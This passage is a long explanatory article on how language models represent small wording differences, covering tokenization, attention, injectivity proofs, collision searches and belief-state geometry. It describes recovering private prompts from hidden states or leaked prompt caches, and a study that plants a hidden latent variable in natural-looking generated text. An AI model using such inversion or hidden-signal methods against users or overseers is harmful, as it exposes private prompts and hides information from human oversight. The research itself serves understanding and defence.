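# Near-identical prompts: how language models represent small differences in wording, and when those differences change the output

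## What happens inside a language model when one character of the prompt changes?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat assistants and coding tools run on these models and build an answer by repeating this step, sometimes thousands of times. People who want the same thing from a model rarely type the same prompt. For example, one person ends the sentence with a full stop and another leaves it off. Usually both get the same answer, but sometimes they don't. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much a model's output changes when the wording changes and the request stays the same.

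The surface form of a prompt is how it is written (spelling, punctuation, spacing, casing, layout, choice of synonym), as opposed to what it asks. A meaning-preserving edit changes the surface form but leaves the request the same to a competent reader. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tried extra and missing spaces, random changes of case, extra punctuation, typing errors and synonyms, and counted all of these as preserving meaning. Whether an edit preserves meaning is a reader's judgement, so the boundary is imprecise. For example, "big" and "large" are interchangeable before "house" but not before "sister".

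A simple example is the pair of prompts "Name the capital of Spain Answer:" and "Name the capital of Spain. Answer:", which differ only by a full stop. Any competent reader would treat them as the same request.

### From text to vectors

The network itself works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space joined to a word. A typical tokenizer would cut the first prompt into seven tokens: "Name", "the", "capital", "of", "Spain", "Answer" and the colon. The second prompt has eight, with the full stop in sixth place. (An added character sometimes re-cuts its neighbours too. Here it just adds one token.)

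The model looks up each token in a large table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The colon has the same embedding in both prompts, as does "Spain". At this stage, the prompts differ only by one extra vector and a shift of one place for the two tokens that follow it. The shift matters because models also encode each token's position in the sequence.

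The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The design in question is the decoder-only transformer, which the GPT and Llama families share. For a sense of scale, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) dissects a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back:

vector after this layer = vector after the previous layer + attention output + feed-forward output

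*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a channel that carries information between layers. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

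### How the full stop reaches the other positions

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, while the attention part draws on the current position and all earlier ones. A full stop in sixth place can therefore affect a colon in eighth place only through attention.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as a weighted sum over all positions j up to and including i:

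output at i = Σ (j ≤ i) aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j and W is a matrix of learned weights. The head computes each aᵢⱼ by scoring how well the state at i matches the state at j, then converting the scores into shares that add up to one. The condition j ≤ i, called the causal mask, prevents each position from using information from later positions.

The first five positions, "Name" to "Spain", have the same hidden states in both prompts at every layer, because nothing to their left has changed and they have no access to what lies to their right. The prompts first differ at the sixth position, where the second prompt has a full stop, whose hidden state draws on the five words before it. "Answer" comes next and now has one more position to draw on. Its attention shares add up to one, so any share that goes to the full stop has to come from "Spain", "capital" and the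 rest. The colon draws on the full stop directly and also on "Answer", whose state the full stop has already altered in the layer below.

A change to the prompt can affect the answer more through other tokens than directly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced a more consequential insertion, the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?", through Google's model Gemma 3-12B. They used activation patching, in which they ran the prompt with and without "not", swapped one internal value from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer moved. The direct path from "not" to the last position had little effect. Most of the effect went first to the words "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, then from those words and other tokens to the last position in layers 22 to 25.

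A difference at one position can thus change the hidden state at every later position. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last position. The result covers "Answer" as well as the colon, because every position is the last position of a shorter prompt that ends there. Comparing the states at the colon requires matching the seventh position in one prompt with the eighth in the other. Yoon and colleagues do this by skipping the inserted token.

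Companies that serve models depend on the same left-to-right structure. They store the computed states for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. Cloudflare's *prompt caching* documentation says that a single different token makes the stored states unusable from that point onward, and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* requires the beginning of the prompt to match exactly. OpenAI says caching can cut the cost of input tokens by up to 90%, so a stray space at the start of a long prompt can make a request much more expensive.

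### From the last position to the answer

Only the last position, here the colon, can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that position's final hidden state. Chat systems usually add tokens after the user's text, so even a full stop at the end of a message can affect later positions.

The model multiplies this final state by another learned matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose that only three tokens were in contention, with these invented logits:

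| Next token | Logit, no full stop | Probability | Logit, full stop | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 9.0 | 86.7% | 8.6 | 76.8% |
| The | 7.0 | 11.7% | 7.3 | 20.9% |
| Barcelona | 5.0 | 1.6% | 5.1 | 2.3% |

Every number has changed, but if the system always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), both prompts still yield "Madrid" and the user sees no difference. If it draws a token at random according to the probabilities (sampling), the reply opens with "The" about one time in eight without the full stop and about one time in five with it. The system then appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the procedure, so one different token early on changes the input to every later step.

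### Two ways to measure the gap

Knowing that two hidden states differ is of little use without knowing by how much. Two measures of the difference are most common in the literature, and they can give conflicting results.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

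Pretend that the colon's hidden state has three numbers instead of 4,096, and that it is a = (2, 1, 2) without the full stop and b = (2, 2, 1) with it. Both vectors have length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Then:

- Euclidean distance: √(0² + 1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41
- Cosine similarity: (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

Multiplying both vectors by ten gives (20, 10, 20) and (20, 20, 10). The distance grows tenfold to 14.1, but the cosine is 800 / (30 × 30), still 0.89. So when two prompts are "further apart" in one layer than in another, their states may point in more different directions, or all the vectors in that layer may only be longer. Liu and Chu avoid this ambiguity in part of their work by first scaling every vector to length 1. The distance then equals √(2 − 2 × cosine), so the two measures carry the same information. For a and b, this distance is 0.47, one third of the original 1.41, because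 both vectors had length 3.

Neither number shows whether a difference matters. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a system that turns whole sentences into vectors. Two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one has "may be" and the other "may very well be", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them gives a similarity of 0.98. By this measure, reversing the meaning is a smaller change than adding two words that barely affect it. SONAR's vectors represent sentences rather than a chat model's hidden states, but cosine similarity is calculated the same way for both, and one word in forty has little effect on the vector's direction.

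### Encoding, using and outputting a difference

"The model is sensitive to the full stop" could mean any of three things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

The weakest claim is that the model encodes the difference, meaning that the two prompts produce different hidden states, so someone with access to those states could work out which prompt went in. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from hidden states. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, uses a stricter test for whether a state encodes an answer. The probe must recover the answer, give the opposite answer on a nearly identical prompt where the opposite is true, and beat dummy probes that stay at chance. The second condition is meant to catch probes that rely on the wording.

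A stronger claim is that the model uses the difference, meaning that later computation depends on it. A probe can't establish this, so researchers have to delete or swap the information and measure the effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did so with tiny models that they had trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet deleting the directions that carried it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. These models have two layers and one head each, so they are limited evidence about larger models, and further tests suggested that the depth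 information does play some part in steering attention. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that flipped the answer when swapped, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

The strongest claim about a difference is that it changes the output. A difference can pass the first two tests without changing the output, and negation is the best example. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built 648 pairs of prompts that differ only by a word such as "not" or "cannot", and ran them through six open models.

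- Encoded: by layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the phrase in question had a "not" in front of it.
- Used: in 95–98% of pairs, the negation moved the logits towards the right answer.
- Output: the right answer actually came out ahead in only 45–58% of the negated prompts, against 92–97% of the plain ones.

The models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Zhou and colleagues attribute this error to attention in the later layers, which promotes the word usually associated with the topic. When they switched off attention from a chosen layer upward, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They report results for the best layer in each model, which makes the gain look larger, but all six models improved.

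Much of the information inside a model is lost when it produces its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always picks the first option even though the correct label can be read from the second option's logit every time. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured this loss in three models that take images as well as text, by asking whether a given object was in a picture and requiring a one-word reply. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects the question didn't mention. The logits for "yes" and "no" held mainly information relevant to the reply, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture, and the reply itself was a single bit. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that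 a model processed two prompts the same way internally.

### The puzzle

In the mechanism described here, a full stop and a "not" are each one more token that later positions can draw on. Nothing in the architecture marks which of them should change the answer. Users want "not" to reverse the answer and a full stop to leave it unchanged, and they have reason to consider a model unreliable if its answer depends on a stray colon. But a model that merged near-identical prompts into one internal state could not distinguish a prompt containing "not" from the same prompt without it.

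Current models often fail to change their answer when a question is negated. Yoon and colleagues put negated questions to eight models, which repeated their original answer in 37–71% of the cases they had got right without the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The more confident a model had been that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more likely it was to answer "Madrid" again when asked for a city that is not the capital.

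## Can two different prompts end in the same internal state?

Adding a full stop after "Spain" in "Name the capital of Spain Answer:" introduces a token that can affect the hidden state at the colon. The full stop's effects could still cancel out, leaving that state unchanged. Researchers call it a collision when two different prompts produce exactly the same hidden state at their last position. If two prompts collided in the final layer, the model would assign them identical next-token probabilities.

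There are good reasons to expect that two different prompts can end in the same internal state. Every layer contains normalization steps, which subtract the average of a vector's entries and rescale the result, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) become the same vector. Normalization is therefore not injective, meaning that it can send two different inputs to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) lists normalization, attention and the linear maps of the feed-forward part as non-injective, and concludes that typical language models are not invertible in the strict sense.

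The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies to the whole model and considers only prompts as inputs, not arbitrary vectors. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and they start out as isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Normalization merges (1, 2, 3) with (11, 12, 13), but this matters only if two prompts actually produce such a pair. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* makes the same distinction and considers all language models invertible when the inputs are restricted to prompts.

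The theorem runs as follows. Take a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Draw its starting parameters at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and train it for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Here s and s′ are prompts, θ stands for all the trained parameters, and r(s; θ) is the final-layer hidden state at the last position of s. The probability is over the random starting parameters, not the choice of prompts. The claim is therefore that, for almost every choice of starting parameters, all pairs of different prompts stay distinct, not just most pairs.

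### The proof

The trick is to hold two prompts fixed and treat the parameters as the variable. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two last states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide at exactly those settings where h(θ) = 0, so the proof has to show that these settings are rare.

It starts from the fact that h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Polynomials and the exponential function are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of such functions, as well as quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer consists of these operations. Normalization qualifies because it adds a small positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero.

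A real-analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. In a model with only two parameters, u and v, the final state might be the single number uv for one prompt and u + v for the other. The prompts collide when uv = u + v, for example at u = v = 2. The solutions form a curve in the plane, and since a curve has no area, a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on it. The same holds with billions of parameters, with "measure zero" in place of "no area". The argument doesn't cover functions that aren't analytic, such as ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. ReLU is the function max(0, u), and it is zero for every negative u, which is half the line. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem but leaves ReLU networks outside the formal result for this reason.

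The proof must also rule out the possibility that h is zero everywhere, which would happen if the architecture erased the difference between two prompts whatever the parameters. To do this, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one parameter setting that separates the prompts, even if the resulting model would be useless. For example, the two Spain prompts have seven and eight tokens. If all attention and feed-forward weights are zero, the layers add nothing, so the last state is the colon's embedding plus a vector for position seven or eight. Giving those positions different vectors separates the prompts.

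If the prompts have the same length and the same last token but differ earlier (say, a comma in place of a full stop), the construction uses one attention head in the first layer. The last position attends mostly to the first position where the prompts differ, and the head copies a signal from there in one prompt and nothing in the other. By the paper's inequality, about three quarters of the attention is enough to make the final states differ. So h is not identically zero, and this pair collides with probability zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them collides is also zero, so an untrained model gives every prompt a different final state with probability one.

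Training raises an objection, because gradient descent does not choose parameters at random. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. To cause collisions with positive probability, a step would have to map a region of parameter space that has volume into a set that has none. A badly chosen step size can do this. Suppose there is one parameter and the loss is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ. If η = 1, one step moves every starting point to 0. If η = ½, the step only halves θ, so different starting points stay different.

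For the full model, Nikolaou and colleagues use the determinant of the training step's derivative matrix, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume. They show that this determinant is positive when all parameters are zero. Because it is also real-analytic, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. The same argument applies to every later step, including when each step uses only a small batch of the training data.

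### Where the guarantee stops

Someone can build a collision by hand by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other leaves the internal state unchanged. Giving two positions equal vectors has a similar effect if the other weights are also tuned to hide positional information. The probability that random initialization produces either case is zero.

A less artificial exception comes from the way models encode position. The formal model in the proof has a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers need glasses!* that most frontier models encode only the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. In such a model, the prompts "ha" and "ha ha" end in the same state if each "ha" is the same token and nothing comes before them. Every position starts from the same embedding,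 and attention computes a weighted average. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, so the final states match in every layer and for every setting of the parameters.

Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows such cases, because it says that in each layer either some pair of prompts collides at every parameter setting, or the settings that cause collisions have measure zero. Many systems put a special start marker before the prompt, which makes the states differ because each extra "ha" takes some attention away from the marker. The Spain prompts avoid this problem even without the marker, since a head can attend to the full stop that only one of them contains.

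von Strauss extends the training half of the guarantee to other smooth optimizers such as Adam, but has to exclude gradient clipping (capping unusually large updates) and low-precision updates. Developers of large models routinely use both, and whether injectivity can be proved when they do is an open problem. Computers also store parameters with a limited number of digits, so the possible settings form a finite grid, and any finite grid has measure zero. Proving that the settings that cause collisions have measure zero therefore doesn't rule out collisions on a real machine, so real models have to be checked directly.

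### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a large mixed collection of text and Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any model or layer. The smallest distances between any two prompts in four of the models were:

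| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the closest pair in the first layer of Llama is a thousand times further apart than the threshold. (The distances grow with depth, though the vectors themselves may also be getting longer.)

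Most of these pairs, however, combine unrelated texts, such as an encyclopedia entry and a Python script, so they are not a demanding test of whether a model keeps near-identical prompts apart. A narrower search is a better test. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, the team took the ten prompts whose last states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They reported more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collision. Comparing all continuations of each prompt with one another gives that number for Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but only about 13 billion for GPT-2's 50,257, so the GPT-2 search was probably smaller than reported.

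More importantly, continuations of the same prompt differ only in their last token, whose embedding goes straight into the last state. Prompts that differ by a full stop several tokens before the end, with identical words after it, are a harder case, and neither search targeted them.

No search could cover every pair of prompts, since single-token prompts alone give Gemma over 34 billion pairs, and the number grows rapidly with prompt length. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes a similar check on models of genetic sequences, which also found no exact matches. The paper warns that a finite sample can't establish injectivity or show that anyone could recover the input in practice.

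### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested recovery directly with an algorithm called SIPIT, which reconstructs the prompt from left to right using the hidden states at every position in one layer. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier states, so once the earlier tokens are known, the next state depends on only one unknown token.

Suppose that the vocabulary is "red", "green" and "blue", that each hidden state has two numbers, and that the secret prompt is "green red". The observer holds the model and the two observed states, and runs the model on each candidate in turn. With invented numbers:

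| Position | If "red" | If "green" | If "blue" | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.3) | (0.4, 1.1) | (−0.7, 0.5) | (0.4, 1.1) |
| 2, after "green" | (0.9, −0.3) | (0.1, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.2) | (0.9, −0.3) |

Only "green" reproduces the first state, and with "green" in place, only "red" reproduces the second. The search takes at most three trials per position, so the maximum number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. A 20-token prompt in GPT-2 takes at most about a million trials, although there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, so it rarely needs close to the maximum.

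SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's internal states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on guessing plausible English. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. SIPIT also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their weights quantized to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

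This is better evidence than the collision counts, because at each position the right token has to beat every close competitor. But it concerns the states at all positions taken together, and finding the full stop is easy when its own hidden state is available. The theorem implies that the colon's state alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the states at every position in GPT-2. It relies on the theorem to establish that there is exactly one correct answer, and focuses on computing that answer efficiently.

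An attacker trying to recover a private prompt may have the internal states at every position in it. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked prompt caches and argue that firms should protect stored states as strictly as the text itself.

### When prompts come too close to separate

A year before the injectivity theorem, Barbero and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict it. They compared a prompt with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two prompts' states at the last token get arbitrarily close as the prompt gets longer. They call this representational collapse.

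The "ha" prompts show how it works. Put a start marker in front and suppose that the last position spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The marker contributes 1 and each "ha" contributes 0, so with n repeats the attention output is 1/(n + 1). The layer adds this to what the position already holds, say 1, which gives a state of 1 + 1/(n + 1). Many models run in a 16-bit number format called bf16, in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 lie 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Rounding to the nearest available value gives:

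| Repeats | Exact state | Exact state with one more "ha" | Stored state | Stored state with one more "ha" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0909 | 1.0833 | 1.0938 | 1.0859 |
| 20 | 1.0476 | 1.0455 | 1.0469 | 1.0469 |
| 100 | 1.0099 | 1.0098 | 1.0078 | 1.0078 |

At 20 repeats, the exact values still differ, but the machine stores the same number for both. A real model's state has thousands of entries, and a difference in any one of them makes the states different, so the states in real models should stay different for more repeats than in this toy model.

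The final states of two different prompts can become nearly identical as the prompts get longer. Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of 1s, then added another 1 to the string. By about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of machine precision. With varied digits, this happened at greater lengths, but the difference still tended to shrink as the strings grew.

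They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long run of ones that ended in a zero. It started answering "one" when the sequence reached around 300 digits. This is less direct evidence for the theory, because nobody outside Google can inspect Gemini's internal states and the two prompts differ by more than a repeated token. Adding a hint that the digit might not be a one helped a lot, which suggests that the model retained some information about the zero. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the lengths at which they fail can't be used to predict where current systems would fail.

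When the researchers put a comma after every third digit, the states stayed well apart, even though a person copying out a long number would consider those commas optional.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum length and use exact numbers, while Barbero and colleagues let the length grow and point out that real hardware rounds numbers. In the toy model, the exact difference between n and n + 1 repeats is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). This is never zero, which is all that injectivity requires, but it falls below any positive threshold as n grows.

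The exact theorem can't carry over to every prompt on real hardware, as a counting argument shows. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Picking one token out of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. The model accepts prompts many times longer than that. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, and this count can't be used to identify which ones collide.

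On ordinary text, 16 bits seem to be plenty. von Strauss ran Llama-3 and Qwen models in bf16 on prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts and found no two identical last-token states in any layer. The same paper works out how much rounding a set of states can tolerate. If the closest two states are a distance m apart, moving every state by less than m/2 can't make any of them meet. Move those two by exactly m/2 towards each other, and they meet in the middle. (SIPIT tolerates noise up to the same limit, with m as the smallest gap between candidate tokens.)

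To test this, von Strauss rounded the stored states more and more coarsely. At 8 bits per number, there were no collisions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The 4-bit rounding was crude, with about 16 evenly spaced levels per layer and the spacing set by the largest entry. If that entry were 100, the levels would be about 13 apart, and every entry smaller than about 6.7 would become zero. As von Strauss acknowledges, a more careful scheme might well produce fewer collisions.

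This is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues finding no collisions in their tests of models with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model that still computes its states at higher precision, whereas rounding the states themselves can make nearby states identical.

von Strauss also reports that the distance between states per differing token shrinks as prompts get longer, and reads this as a sign that long prompts are harder to separate. It is weak evidence for that. The measurement uses randomly chosen pairs, and two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position. Dividing by the number of differing positions makes the figure fall with length even if the states are as far apart as ever. To learn what happens to a single edit in a long prompt, one has to make a single edit.

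### How little a difference can be

Injectivity requires different prompts to produce different internal states, but it sets no minimum size for the difference. A difference of 10⁻³⁰⁰ satisfies it, as does one of 0.62. It also doesn't require any part of the model to respond to the difference.

The result extends to the output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that different prompts almost surely produce different next-token probabilities, under the same assumptions and with the same caveat about finite precision. Even a stray space therefore almost surely changes the probabilities, but the change may be as small as a shift in the ninth decimal place of the probability of "Madrid". People who complain that a model is sensitive to spaces mean larger changes than that.

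Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails to find some property of the prompt in the last state, the reason can't be missing information. That is right in exact arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers can use a given difference. Encryption is also injective, meaning that different messages give different ciphertexts. The ciphertext contains the whole message, but reading it requires the key.

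Injectivity has little to do with understanding, since the proof shows that it holds even before training begins. A transformer with random parameters outputs gibberish, but it almost surely gives "Name the capital of Spain Answer:" a different final state when there is a full stop after "Spain".

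## Why would training preserve differences that carry little meaning?

The gap between the two Spain prompts exists before training, but training could shrink it to almost nothing. The main reason to expect otherwise is that training rewards prediction, and almost every detail of a text is of some use in predicting the rest.

At each position in the training text, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 99% gives 0.01 nats. Training lowers the average penalty, so it favors preserving any detail that helps reduce it, even if the detail means little to a reader.

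### When two histories can be merged

A predictor that stores as little as possible would sort histories (all the text before the current position) into groups and store only the group. Two histories that make the same next token likely can't always share a group, because they may lead to different tokens later. For example, "My sister missed the train. Later that" and "My brother missed the train. Later that" both almost certainly continue with "day", but a few words later the pronoun should be "she" in the first and "he" in the second.

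*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) gives the correct rule, which is that two histories belong in the same group only if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. One can find the groups in stages, first sorting histories by their distribution over the next token, then splitting those groups by the distribution over the next two tokens, then three, and so on.

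Shai, Marzen and colleagues use a process that makes this easy to see, in a 2024 paper whose main experiments come up below. The process emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, over and over. Suppose that an observer joins at an unknown point and sees two tokens. If they are "01", they must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so a random bit comes next. If they are "10", they are either the fixed 1 and a random bit that happened to be 0, or a random bit that happened to be 1 and the fixed 0. Both are equally likely. The next two tokens then have these probabilities:

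| Next two tokens | After "01" | After "10" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50% | 0% |
| 01 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 11 | 0% | 25% |

In both columns, the next token is 0 half the time, so a predictor that only compared next-token probabilities would treat the two histories as the same. It would then mispredict the second token ahead.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that their groups predict the future as well as the full history does. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping that predicts equally well can only split these groups further, ignoring cases with probability zero. A perfect predictor may therefore store more detail than it needs, but not less, and the mathematics includes no penalty for useless detail. These theorems apply to ideal predictors of processes whose statistics stay constant over time. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained transformer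 behaves like an ideal predictor.

### Belief states in trained models

To predict the 0-1-random process, an observer has to track how likely it is to be at each of its three stages. This set of probabilities is the belief state. (The name doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) Each new token x updates it by Bayes' rule:

new probability of stage j ∝ Σᵢ old probability of stage i × P(emit x and move to j, given i)

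If each stage has probability one third at the start, then after the tokens "10" the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with probability one half each.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes like this, calculated the correct belief state for every sequence, and tested whether a linear map could recover it from the residual stream. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the correct points form a fractal. A linear map from the model's final-layer residual stream, which had 64 numbers per position, reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state was paired with which final-layer state, the map sent everything to the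 centre of the triangle, so the fit wasn't just a result of having 64 numbers.

Their other process is a better test of whether training keeps details that aren't needed to predict the next token. The process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them imply the same next-token probabilities, but the model still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

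This result required combining the residual stream from all layers, because no single layer contained all the information and the final layer represented it poorly. That makes sense, since the final layer only has to produce the next token and can drop information that is useful only for predicting later ones.

A distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and Shai and colleagues argue that a model trained on next-token prediction will predict that later token less well if it has discarded the distinction. For recurrent networks, which carry one state forward and can't look back at earlier tokens, this follows from a theorem. A transformer predicting "she" can attend directly to "sister", so its state at "that" doesn't have to contain the sister's sex. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is much less obvious and treat it as a hypothesis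 that their results support. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear arrangement that training happens to produce.

Their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without training them. They filled the prompt with 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those before. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the team replaced the belief state inside the model with a different one, the output probabilities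 moved towards those the new belief state implied. Inserting an arbitrary belief state did not have this effect.

Some of the high R² has little to do with tracking a hidden state, since sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it also gave surprisingly good fits in most families of processes. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. They leave open whether information that the next token doesn't need influences later predictions, a question on which the argument about the future depends.

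### A full stop as evidence about the document

Real text also has hidden variables, such as the kind of document. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, point out that small differences in style often correlate with the writer's personality, mood or social norms, even when the writer wants the same thing. A model trained on human text can learn these correlations from details as small as a full stop.

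Suppose that a line of text is equally likely to come from a formal document or a chat, and that 90% of formal lines end in a full stop, against 30% of chat lines. (These rates are invented.) If the line ends in a full stop, then

P(formal | full stop) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The full stop raises the probability that the text is formal from 0.50 to 0.75. A missing full stop is stronger evidence, because it lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

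This affects what comes next. Suppose the next line opens with "However" in 10% of formal texts and 2% of chats. A predictor that ignores the full stop should give "However" a probability of 6%. One that uses it should give 8% after a full stop and 3% without one. Using the full stop reduces the average loss by only about 0.006 nats per line, but a full stop can help predict many later words, and the pattern recurs throughout a huge amount of training text.

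The same full stop matters much less when the context already makes clear whether the text is formal. If the text begins "Dear Sir or Madam", the odds that it is formal might be 99 to 1 before considering the full stop. Assuming that the two clues are independent within each kind of text, a full stop raises the probability from 99% to 99.7%, and its absence lowers it to 93.4%. That is a difference of about 6 percentage points, compared with 62.5 without the greeting.

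*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested whether a model can pick up clues this faint by hiding a variable in ordinary-looking prose. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its residual stream in one of eight directions, switching direction every 20 tokens or so. Jerpelea chose directions that were unrelated to one another and hard for a reader to spot. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the active direction, so 20 tokens together carried one or two nats, enough to change the odds by a factor of roughly three to seven.

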